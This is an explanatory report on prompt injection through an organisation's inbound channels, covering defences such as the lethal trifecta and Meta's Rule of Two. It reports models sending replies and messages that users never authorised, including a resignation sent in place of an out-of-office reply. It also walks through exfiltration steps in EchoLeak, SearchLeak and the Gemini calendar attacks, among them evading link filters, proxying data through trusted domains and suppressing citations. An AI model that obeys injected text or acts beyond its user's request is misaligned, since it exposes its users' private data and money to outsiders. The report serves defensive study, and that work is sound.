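# Email, Web Forms, Support Tickets and Chat as Routes into an Organisation's AI Systems

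## How outside messages reach an organisation's AI systems

Organisations receive a great deal of text from people they do not employ. Customers email a support address, suppliers send invoices, sales prospects fill in a form, and partners post in a shared chat channel. An inbound channel is any route by which text from outside enters the organisation. For most of the history of office computing, people read these messages, and software did little more than deliver and sort them. Many organisations now use a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in response, to summarise, file or answer them.

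AI tools for handling messages appeal to organisations mostly because they save time. *Need or Reputation?* (2026), a paper on language models as gatekeepers, cites a six-month field experiment across 66 firms in which knowledge workers with a generative AI tool saved about two hours a week on email. Vendors have also made these tools easy to switch on. Zendesk (2025), which sells customer-support software, extended AI-written replies to email and web forms on all its Suite and Support plans. Those channels had previously sent only links to help articles.

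The security problem is prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. An attacker can type this text directly into a chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a support ticket. *AI Insights*, guidance that the UK government updated in March 2026, gives the example of instructions hidden in an image attached to an email, and warns that internal systems are vulnerable as well as public chatbots. These attacks can work because a model receives instructions and data as one run of text, with no reliable marking to distinguish them.

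### One email, from arrival to consequence

When a customer emails a retailer to ask where a parcel is, the mail server delivers the message to the retailer's support address. In the set-up from Salesforce's *Create Basic Service Channels*, the retailer's mail system then forwards the message to an address that Salesforce generates, and Salesforce opens a case without an employee having to look at the message first. A case, which most other vendors call a ticket, is a record that holds the customer's message, the replies and any notes that staff add.

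The ticket is stored in a database with everyone else's. *Before the Ticket* (2026), which describes a support assistant at Purdue University's research computing centre, reports that such tickets contain names, file paths, project identifiers and occasionally credentials. The centre's rules barred the developers from sending ticket text to any external service, so they ran the models on the university's own systems. This keeps the text away from an outside supplier but doesn't prevent a ticket from steering the model.

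Next, the message has to reach a model. According to Zendesk's *Managing AI agents connected to email channels*, a public comment on an email ticket by default fires a trigger, a rule that sends the AI agent the ticket's title and latest comment. The customer normally writes both. The trigger also sends the ticket's tags, its channel, the requester's identifier and the author's role, partly so that the AI agent can ignore replies from staff. It fires when the ticket opens and again at each update, so a sender who gets an unhelpful answer can write back and try again.

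A customer's email becomes one part of the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it produces an answer, including instructions, messages and documents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) lists what else the context contains at Nubank, a digital bank with over 100 million users: the agent's role and rules, step-by-step routines adapted from the procedures that human staff follow, reply templates, descriptions of the available tools, and a working memory of what the conversation has established so far.

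Retrieval, a search step, also adds stored messages or documents to the context. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI support agent at Airbnb that reads a case without the customer's personal details. The agent runs three to five searches over an internal knowledge base and typically fetches about six articles. Because it builds its searches from the case, the customer's wording affects which company documents enter the context.

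The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to another program to, for example, send an email or query a database. An agent is an AI system that can act through tools as well as write text. At Nubank the model works in a loop: it reasons about the request, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes, fails or needs the customer's input again. Gupta and colleagues say a support agent usually has 5 to 15 tools, and Nubank's include ones that reissue a card or adjust a payment plan. Gupta and colleagues contrast agents with workflows, in which the developer fixes the order of the steps. They draw this distinction for engineering reasons, but it also matters for security, because a hostile message can influence more of what happens next when the model chooses the steps.

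Microsoft (2026) compares an agent's tools to the ability to run code inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment whose limits are what the agent can do. Someone who influences the agent's plan can trigger operations within those limits without breaking into any system.

The message about the lost parcel probably leads to a tracking query and a polite reply. The ticket remains, though, and other software, including a second language model, may read it long after the first model has dealt with it. *RAILS* (2026), for example, describes a production system that uses a language model to sort support tickets into clusters.

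### Who can write to each channel

Anyone who knows or guesses an email address can send a message to it. A model reads the message when an employee asks an assistant about the inbox, or when software passes each new email to an agent. Some agents do a lot before a person is involved. The bot in Pega's *Agentic Email* (2026) reads the message and its attachments, works out what the customer wants, creates the case and asks for missing information. Oracle's *Configure automatic response to new inbound email requests* describes an agent that replies before any service request exists. If the customer confirms that the reply solved the problem, the agent never creates a request, so a message can be answered without entering the queue that staff work through. The system in *Email as the Interface to Generative AI Models* (2025), built to automate administrative tasks, is designed to treat the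 body of every email as instructions, so its security depends on who can send email to that inbox.

Whether an outside invitation appears on a user's calendar depends largely on one setting. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* lists three options: add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. Known senders include contacts, colleagues and anyone the user has interacted with before, so a short, innocent exchange may be enough to qualify. Brown University tells its users that known-senders-only is the new default, and that switching back lets scammers put fake events directly on a calendar. A model may then read the event when someone asks about their week. Microsoft lists calendar events among the data available to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software.

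Any visitor to a website can use its contact and sales forms. Salesforce's web form can collect up to 5,000 new cases a day. Freshworks, another support vendor, sends tickets from email, its support portal, feedback widgets and contact forms to the same AI agent, which searches public help articles and replies by email. Every ticket must include the requester's email address, which the agent needs to reply but which is weak evidence of who is writing. Sales enquiries usually go into a customer database instead of a support queue, and a model may not read them until a salesperson asks for a summary.

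Support portals often require a login, so only account holders can send messages, but they can still write anything they like. An organisation can also easily connect an AI agent to more channels. In Zendesk, for example, the default trigger covers only email, but an administrator can add web forms by changing a few of its conditions.

Outsiders can often send messages to an organisation's workplace chat. Microsoft Teams allows chats from all external domains by default, according to Microsoft, though the recipient can accept or block them. Slack offers shared channels that include people from other companies. When a member uses Slack's AI features, ranking software finds relevant messages and includes them in the request to the model. Slack limits this to messages the member can already read, which stops the assistant from exposing a colleague's private conversations but still allows it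 to use a guest's post in a shared channel. Slack also lists measures against prompt injection among its safeguards.

A public chatbot takes text from anyone who opens the page, and the model reads it at once. Voicemail is a less obvious route, since a phone system that transcribes a recording and emails the transcript to an employee puts the caller's words in the inbox as text. Speech in meetings can be transcribed too, and Sanfilippo's *Copilot for Microsoft 365 Architecture* includes transcripts of Teams meetings in the data that Copilot draws on.

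### Three ways a model comes to act on a message

The harm a message can do depends heavily on what triggers the model. Sometimes the trigger is a user's request. When a Copilot user types one, the software adds relevant material from the emails, chats and documents that the user is allowed to open, a step Microsoft calls grounding. A hostile email only has to turn up in this search to reach the model, so the user need not mention it or know it exists. The user does read the answer in the application, which gives some protection. At Airbnb, staff review every case, and a script rejects any quotation that does not match its cited article word for word. This keeps invented quotations from the reviewer, but the script can't check whether advice based on the quotations is right.

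In other set-ups, the message starts an agent with nobody watching. *Event trigger overview* explains how this works in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. An event, such as a new row in a database, produces a payload, or packet of text about the event, which the agent receives as a message. The person who built the agent can also put instructions in the payload, so it can contain both those instructions and text from a stranger.

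An agent of this kind also tends to have more permissions than the sender. Event triggers in Copilot Studio use the credentials of the agent's maker, and Microsoft warns that other users might access data or perform actions with those credentials. Zendesk recommends that if an organisation gives its AI agent a dedicated sender account, it make that account an administrator. Building such an agent doesn't take specialist skill. In Microsoft's beginners' module *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*, the learner creates a trigger for new email in a monitored inbox.

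In the remaining arrangement, an outsider converses directly with the agent, sees each answer and can use it to adjust the next message. Microsoft (2026) describes an attacker who questions a support chatbot to find out what tools and sources it has, then extracts customer information from them. That chatbot requires no login. Nubank's design requires authentication for access to customer data. This ties each request to an account, but an account holder can still write a hostile message.

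### What the older checks looked for

An organisation's security perimeter is the set of points where it checks what comes in from parties it does not control. For email, these checks developed in response to a few dangers. Scanners look for malware in attachments, and link checkers compare web addresses with lists of known malicious sites. Spam filters assess the sender's reputation and how closely the message resembles earlier spam. Authentication checks test whether a message came from the domain in its sender address. Microsoft's versions include Safe Links, Safe Attachments and Zero-hour Auto Purge, which removes delivered messages later found to be malicious.

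Most of these checks find nothing in a plain paragraph sent from a genuine account with no link or attachment. That was a reasonable limit while only people read the mail, because text could not run and could do damage only by persuading someone to act. Organisations managed that risk with staff training and rules such as requiring a second signature on payments. Firms did sometimes pay fake invoices, but a person still had to decide to act on the message. An agent with an email tool and a database connection can act on a message without a person making that decision.

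Coverage also differs between channels. A web form may write straight to a database and never pass through the mail filter. In chat, protection can depend on which organisation hosts the conversation. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Teams Security Settings Can Be Overruled By Guest Tenants* (2025) reports research by the security firm Ontinue, which found that employees who join another organisation's Teams environment as guests lose their own employer's protections and get only the host's.

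### What a sender may want

Some senders try to steal data. In Microsoft's (2026) main scenario, a finance agent processes everything that reaches an invoice mailbox. It can search a company policy file, update customer records and email a confirmation to the sender. An attacker sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search for unrelated sensitive information and include the results in the confirmation email. This is exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone who is not entitled to it. Every tool the attack uses also has a legitimate use. Microsoft says that observed and emerging techniques inspired its scenarios, and it uses them to present a product that blocks such tool calls. The scenarios are good evidence of how an attack would run, but they do not show how often attacks succeed.

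Other senders want the agent to do something. Pega demonstrates its email bot on a customer's request for a higher credit limit, and someone without a good case for an increase might try to influence the bot. Pega's bot escalates to a person when the work needs a human decision. Whether an attacker gains anything then depends on how the system recognises that a human decision is needed, and on what the person sees when the request is escalated.

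An outside message can distort an AI system's summary or ranking even if the system has no tools. A supplier might want a complaint about its product to look trivial, or a sales prospect might want to rank first. This distortion can happen even without an attack. The clustering system in *RAILS* relies mainly on prompts for control, and weaker models have filed non-English tickets as noise, so a manager who reads only the clusters would miss those customers.

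An attacker's slowest aim is to make a lasting change to what the system remembers. *AI Insights* mentions poisoning retrieval sources, which means getting malicious content into the material a model later searches. Support tickets can be a route for this, because some support systems learn from them. *SiriusHelper* (2026) describes an assistant for operators of big-data platforms. A language model labels each ticket, and the system converts suitable ones into standard procedures and adds these to the knowledge base to keep the assistant current without relying solely on manual curation. If a false statement survived the conversion, the assistant would present it as company guidance to people who never saw the original ticket.

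## Why a model may act on a message it was only asked to read

### How a database keeps commands and data apart

Databases had a similar weakness before language models did. Suppose a retailer's web page has a box where customers type an order number, and a program turns that entry into a command in SQL, the language most databases use. A careless programmer may write the program so that it pastes the customer's text straight into the command. In an attack called SQL injection, a customer can then type a fragment of SQL instead of a number and change what the command does, perhaps reading or deleting every order.

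Parameterised queries solve this problem. The program first sends the database a command with a gap in it, and the database works out what the command means. The program then supplies the customer's text separately, as a value for the gap. The text can't alter the command, even if it is valid SQL, so the programmer doesn't have to recognise hostile entries. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) compares this with the way modern processors can mark regions of memory as non-executable, so that nothing stored there runs as a program.

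### One sequence of tokens

A language model has no built-in separation between text it should only read and instructions it should follow. Software converts the whole context, including the email, into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The model then repeatedly predicts the next token from everything before it. Developers often put markers around the email to label it as outside material, but these markers are tokens in the same sequence, so they influence the prediction without enforcing anything. Any separation the model achieves comes from training on many examples of text that it should treat as material to work on.

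A model trained to separate instructions from the text it reads can still fail to do so. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the source of a text more by how it sounds than by its label.

Zverev and colleagues worked out a way to measure separation. They take a task *s*, such as judging whether a business report sounds positive, and some data *d*, the report itself. They add a probe *x*, a short unrelated request such as a question about the name for a group of crows. The model *g* receives the probe once with the instructions and once with the data, and the separation score is the average difference between its outputs:

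sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and E is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that joined its two inputs together would score zero. Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so the practical version checks for a telltale word, which is "murder" in the crow example. Among the cases where the word appears when the probe is in the instructions, the score is the share where the word is absent when the probe is in the data. None of the models tested in 2024 separated instructions from data well. Those models are now old, but the definition is still useful.

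The paper's email example shows the problem without an attacker. It simulates an email client on Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model, which was told to summarise the user's messages and never to act on requests inside them. In one message, a colleague planning a team-building event asked the recipient to send a confirmation. The model called the email tool and sent one.

Current designs lack a boundary between instructions and data, and researchers are trying to add one. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that rotates the numerical representation of data, so the same word reaches the model in a different form depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or the data. This makes the two easier to tell apart, though the model still has to learn to treat them differently.

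### The confused deputy

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the comparison has become dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the NCSC in December 2025, David C accepts that the two look alike but worries that security professionals who have dealt with SQL injection will expect prompt injection to have a similar fix. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such distinction, so filters, markers and training are all attempts to add one. He concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection in the way that programmers can fix SQL injection.

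SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Organisations are now building language models into most of their applications, and prompt injection, the similar attack on these models, may have no complete fix.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its privileges for a party that lacks them. The classic example is in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a lightly altered story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the company had given it permission to write files in its own directory, which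 also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the company's bills because it had permission to write there.

Hardy argues that the compiler went wrong because it had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to show which one it was using. His solution was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

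An email agent is much like the compiler, because it works with the mailbox owner's authority on text that anyone can send. But the compiler followed fixed code, so engineers could rewrite it to present the right capability for each action. An agent's model chooses the action after reading everybody's text together, and nobody can reliably establish whose text led to the choice. This is why David C calls the model inherently confusable. He recommends putting the main safeguards outside the model to limit what it can do if it is deceived.

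He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. A stranger who emails a retailer has no access to the customer database, so the model reading the email shouldn't have access either. A support agent can still be useful under this rule, because customers may see their own orders, provided the retailer can confirm which customer is writing.

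### Honest messages are full of requests

Business emails are usually sent to give instructions. Customers ask for refunds and suppliers ask for payment. A filter that removed every instruction would remove most of the requests the organisation needs to handle. Because instructions are so common, finding one in a message is weak evidence of an attack. To identify an attack, the organisation has to know whom the instruction addresses and whether the sender has the authority to give it.

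*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and claims that the head of department has approved it. The agent should take the approval into account if it is real, but if it isn't, the same words are an attempted fraud. An agent that disregards everything in the email avoids the fraud but also ignores a genuine approval.

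The 2024 separation paper, which Abdelnabi also co-wrote, used a different standard and treated any execution of instructions in data as a failure. The newer standard comes from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and on what terms it may be shared. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five criteria to an agent's actions. In the refund case, the last criterion is the doubtful one, because it depends on whose authority the agent would be acting under.

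They also prove a limited result about what any agent can achieve. An agent may have the same evidence, including the results of every check it can run, whether an approval is genuine or invented by an attacker. It then has no basis for treating the two cases differently, so it acts with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − *p*. Lowering either probability raises the other.

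More evidence can help an agent tell the two cases apart. It might look up the approval in the finance system, ask the user, or check a cryptographic signature. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not show that indistinguishable pairs always exist, since this depends on what a particular agent can verify. The theorem is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. An agent can check a refund approval that leaves a record, but it may be unable to check an email warning that an important client is about to leave. They expect such cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

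The experiments suggest that models also make mistakes where the answer ought to be easier. They used 4,200 pairs of professional emails that differ in a single clause. In one version, the clause claims that someone has already authorised the recipient's assistant to act. In the other, it makes a neutral request or mentions that an automatic reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, sent a reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. The model went beyond the user's request about half the time, and the claim of authority made little difference.

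Some of those replies are debatable, because the developer's instructions allowed actions that matched verifiable company policy, and a polite acknowledgement does little damage. Going beyond the user's request would matter far more if the tool made payments.

An honest message can also contain one request the assistant should carry out and another it shouldn't. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested 100 threads in which a colleague forwarded an outside contact's email and asked for two things: an internal job within the assistant's remit, such as opening a ticket, and a message to the outside contact that the person the assistant worked for had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the person the assistant worked for stated in advance that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero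 for the other two. Stating the limits clearly helped a great deal, at least when nobody was trying to get around them.

A history of routine requests also made models less likely to act on a request the user hadn't authorised. In another test, the user let a sender ask the assistant for one kind of task, and the sender later asked for something outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time with no earlier exchanges, and 7.0% of the time after a run of routine requests. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an attacker who took part in the early exchanges could use them to widen what the assistant accepts. Any customer who can open a ticket and keep replying could try this.

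### Limiting what the agent can reach

An organisation that can't be sure a model will disregard a hostile message can still decide what the model has access to. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three features that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who can reach an agent with all three can get the agent to collect private data and send it out.

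An assistant that reads a purchasing manager's inbox has access to private contracts and prices, and to untrusted email from suppliers and strangers. If it can also send email, one hostile message could cause it to find and forward a contract. Removing the email tool may not be enough. Willison also counts loading an image from a web address, or showing a link for the user to click, as outward communication, because the address can carry the stolen data. He considers outward communication generally easier to remove than access to private data or exposure to untrusted content, and says that vendors have usually fixed reported flaws by closing off such routes.

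Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It is meant to apply until research produces a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties should not operate autonomously, and Meta requires at least some supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Property [C] is broader than Willison's external communication because it also covers changes of state, such as deleting a record or changing a supplier's bank details, even if no data leaves the organisation.

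Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical inbox assistant, Email-Bot. It could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes [A]. It could run without sensitive data, for instance in a test environment, which removes [B]. Or it could send new emails only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts [C].

The purchasing manager can't make much use of the first two options, because new suppliers write in all the time and an assistant with no access to the real inbox has nothing to summarise. Restricting the assistant to trusted senders also protects less than it appears to, because a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's email. The remaining option is to restrict what the assistant can send. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) cautions that approval before a message goes out does not undo the agent's earlier reading of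 sensitive records, and that the data may still leave by another permitted route. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

Some attacks don't involve stealing data. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of the company's own browser agent in which an automated attacker placed a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. The trifecta is about data theft, so it doesn't address this case, but the Rule of Two does because the agent read untrusted mail, had access to the user's accounts and could send messages.

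A false summary can cause harm even when an organisation follows both rules. Suppose the purchasing manager's assistant can only read and summarise, with no tools, images or links. A supplier's email causes the assistant to write in its summary that someone has already verified the supplier's new bank account. Relying on this, the manager approves a payment to the wrong account. The organisation loses money although the assistant sent nothing and changed nothing. Willison quotes a similar limitation from OpenAI's documentation, that an injection can still affect the accuracy of a response in Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outbound requests.

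Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the problems its rule leaves open, but describes it as a lower-consequence outcome. That seems reasonable for a newsletter digest, but much less so for a summary that someone uses to approve payments.

### How much risk remains

The theoretical argument shows that nobody can guarantee what a model will do with a hostile message, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed. A model that has learned to ignore instructions in email may do so nearly every time, even though nothing guarantees it will. For example, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 model resisted attacks in all 129 of the company's browser scenarios, though attackers reached a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan.

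Willison considers even 99% protection a failing grade in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance that at least one worked, and emails cost almost nothing to send. Real attempts are not independent, though. A model that resists one message will probably resist close copies of it, and repeated failures may alert the organisation. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the calculation implies. A success rate from a test is therefore a poor guide to the chance of an actual breach.

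Model developers mostly accept that they cannot guarantee protection against prompt injection. OpenAI says in its post on Atlas that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" and compares it to online scams. It argues that it can make attacks harder and more expensive by continually finding new ones with its own automated attacker, training the model against them and adding other safeguards. Anthropic also trains its models to resist injections and has described a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk.

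OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. A sensible employer expects some customers to lie to the worker and succeed, so it sets rules and has a separate system cap the refunds. OpenAI wants organisations to limit the damage from a deceived agent in the same way. It does not rely on filters because, in its view, recognising a sophisticated attack is like recognising a lie, often without the facts needed to check it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a similar reason.

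The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams and social engineering misleading. The two do differ in important ways. A worker who doubts a message can ask a colleague. Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so a message that deceives one could deceive many. But sharing a model also has an advantage, because developers can retrain it and update every copy.

OpenAI and the NCSC both expect some attacks to succeed, and both advise setting limits that still hold when the model has been deceived. They differ more in how much they expect from training. OpenAI hopes users will eventually trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. The NCSC's David C says that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

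For the retailer's parcel enquiries, an agent that can look up only the sender's own order would be acceptable under either view, since a successful attacker would gain very little. For the finance agent that reads an invoice mailbox and can search internal records, even a very low attack success rate might be unacceptable, because the organisation can't recover confidential data once it has leaked.

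## Researchers' case reports: email and calendar assistants

Several research teams have shown that one message can make an email or calendar assistant leak private data or act without its user's approval. They usually test the product on accounts they control, report the flaw privately to its maker and publish once it is fixed. Their published attacks are proofs of concept, meaning they show that an attack works but involve no real victims.

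A report like this can show that an attack was possible on a named product at a particular time. The evidence is stronger if the maker confirms the flaw, for instance by issuing a CVE, the public identifier of a software flaw. But the report can't show how often attacks happen, because the researchers may be the only people who have tried this one. Researchers also tend to study popular products and publish the attempts that worked, so a product with no published flaws may just be untested.

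Many of those who found these flaws sell security products. Aim Security, whose research team Aim Labs found the best-known flaw, ended its report by recommending its own guardrails. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with words like "first" and "critical", and with claims that existing protections are inadequate. It gives much less reason to doubt that a flaw existed when the affected product's maker has confirmed and fixed it.

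### EchoLeak: one email and no click

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal data by emailing an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the account of the researchers who found it. Reddy and Gujral later published an academic case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), based only on public material. They did not reproduce the attack, so their paper analyses the flaw but does not independently confirm it.

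The attack had to get past several barriers. Reddy and Gujral assume that ordinary email security lets the message through because it is plain text with no malware. Microsoft also ran a classifier meant to stop prompt injections before they reached the model, but it missed this one. According to Ravia, detection is inherently difficult because the email's instructions could easily pass for instructions to the employee. He adds that developers lack good collections of real attacks for training such classifiers.

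The email then sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about something it mentioned. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives staff onboarding and leave of absence as example topics. The attacker couldn't know what the employee would ask, so Aim Labs wrote one long email that covered several common workplace topics. When a question matched, Copilot's retrieval step placed the email in the context beside internal documents, with no barrier to prevent this. Reddy and Gujral see a breach of least privilege, the principle that a system should have only the access its task needs. They argue that the attack would have failed if Copilot never used email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects.

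Once the email was in the context, its instructions directed the model to the most sensitive information there. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, because Copilot had access to data that the sender had no right to. The model could leak anything in its context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mail, files and Teams conversations.

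Copilot couldn't send email, so to get the stolen data out, the researchers had it write a link with the data in the web address. Copilot was supposed to remove external links from its answers, but it recognised only some of the ways to write one. This version of the attack worked only if the employee clicked the link.

They then replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads automatically. Copilot's Content Security Policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images, blocked the attacker's server. So the researchers looked for a trusted Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request. One in SharePoint worked only if the employee accepted an invitation. Another, in Teams, worked without any action by the employee and passed the data to the attacker's server.

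Copilot normally cites the messages it uses, which might have alerted the employee, but the email suppressed the citation. Reddy and Gujral say the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee never has to open the email or click on anything. The employee does have to ask Copilot about a topic that leads it to retrieve the email, so Ravia slightly overstates the case when he says the attack does not rely on specific user behaviour. His team found that Copilot retrieved the email for various topics, but he gives no rate.

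Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft did initial repair work in April and fully repaired the flaw on its servers in May. Microsoft's advisory and Aim Labs' report followed on 11 June, under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw's CVSS severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Customers did not have to install anything, but as far as Aim Labs knows, they had no setting that would have protected them before the repair.

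The Hacker News reported no evidence of malicious exploitation, and Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that the flaw affected no customers. Nothing contradicts this assurance, but a victim would have seen few signs of an attack, so it depends mostly on Microsoft's own records, which outsiders can't check.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised a prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system. That description is misleading if it suggests a real theft. Willison (2025) describes the attack as an extended variant of leaks in a dozen earlier products. EchoLeak seems to be new in that it avoids both limits Ravia attributes to earlier attacks, which either required the user to direct the chatbot to the malicious material or could extract only very restricted data.

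Reddy and Gujral also predict which of eight defences would stop each step of the attack. They expect that strict limits on what the browser can load would stop the leak, and that labels on outside text would not be enough on their own. They refer at one point to "our tests", but state in their limitations section that they ran no experiments.

### SearchLeak: a click on a genuine Microsoft link

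SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) is a flaw in the enterprise version of Copilot's search. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, describes how his team at the security firm Varonis found it. It is easy to confuse with EchoLeak, a separate flaw, because both attacks sent data out in the address of an image, but only SearchLeak requires the victim to click a link.

The link opens a real Microsoft page and carries a search query written by the attacker. Copilot treated this query as instructions and followed them immediately, with the victim's permissions. An attacker could send the link by email, chat or any other channel, and a filter that checked its domain would find a genuine Microsoft one. A safeguard that marked outside email as untrusted would not have applied to the query, because Copilot received it as the user's own search.

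Two more weaknesses let the data out. Copilot neutralised web code in an answer only after finishing it, but the browser displayed the answer as it was written, so an image could load before the protection took effect. The browser's list of trusted domains should still have blocked the attacker's server, but it included Bing, whose image search would fetch any address it was given.

In the demonstration, Taler stole the subject line of an email, which can contain a login code. The attacker's query determined what Copilot looked for, so the attack could reach any email, calendar entry or indexed file the victim could access. That is arguably more than EchoLeak could reach, since Ravia claims access only to material in Copilot's context.

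SearchLeak nevertheless has a lower severity score. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft assigned the CVE on 4 June 2026 and rated the flaw critical, but that its CVSS score was 6.5 because the attack needs a click. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, whereas The Next Web found 6.5 there too. The gap between 9.3 and 6.5 probably overstates the difference in risk, because people click links routinely and have little reason to hesitate over a genuine Microsoft address. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers and says it has no evidence of malicious use.

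### A false warning in a Gemini summary

In July 2025, 0din, a bug-bounty programme for AI flaws, published a much simpler attack on Gemini, Google's assistant. As IT Brew (2025) describes it, the attacker's email contained text invisible to the recipient. When the recipient asked Gemini to summarise the email, the summary included a false warning and a phone number for fake technical support.

This attack succeeds only if the user rings the number and believes whoever answers, and the demonstration doesn't measure how many people would. Users might well trust the warning more than an ordinary scam email, because it appears in the assistant's summary. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) make the same argument about links that Gemini presents to users.

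### Calendar invitations that reach other tools

Nassi and colleagues studied what an attacker could do to Gemini users by sending them an email or calendar invitation, or sharing a document with them. They ran the attacks on their own accounts, against Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. The attacker needed the victim's email address. For calendar attacks, the invitation also had to appear on the victim's calendar, which depends on the settings described earlier. In most demonstrations, the hostile text was the invitation's title.

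In Gemini, a central model plans the work and calls specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices and so on. As safeguards, Google let only the central model launch agents and kept each agent's context private. But the calendar agent still had to report the user's events to the central model, and the report included the hostile title, so the text reached the one part of the system that could launch the other agents. The harmful action often came a turn later, after the user had thanked Gemini for reading out the calendar.

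The attacks made Gemini delete a calendar event, turn on a boiler and open the windows in an apartment. On Android phones, Gemini also opened other apps, which let the researchers estimate the user's location, stream video of the user through Zoom, and collect the titles of six meetings and the subject of an email. The paper lists 14 scenarios as demonstrated, but it presents phishing and a self-spreading worm as extensions of its other attacks and relies on another researcher's demonstration for disinformation.

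The paper then rates each scenario with a method adapted from a car-security standard. Impact is the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, which cover the attacker's equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge and preparation time, and how much the user has to do. The paper gives the share of threats with a high to critical risk as 73%, but its list has 10 of 14, or 71%.

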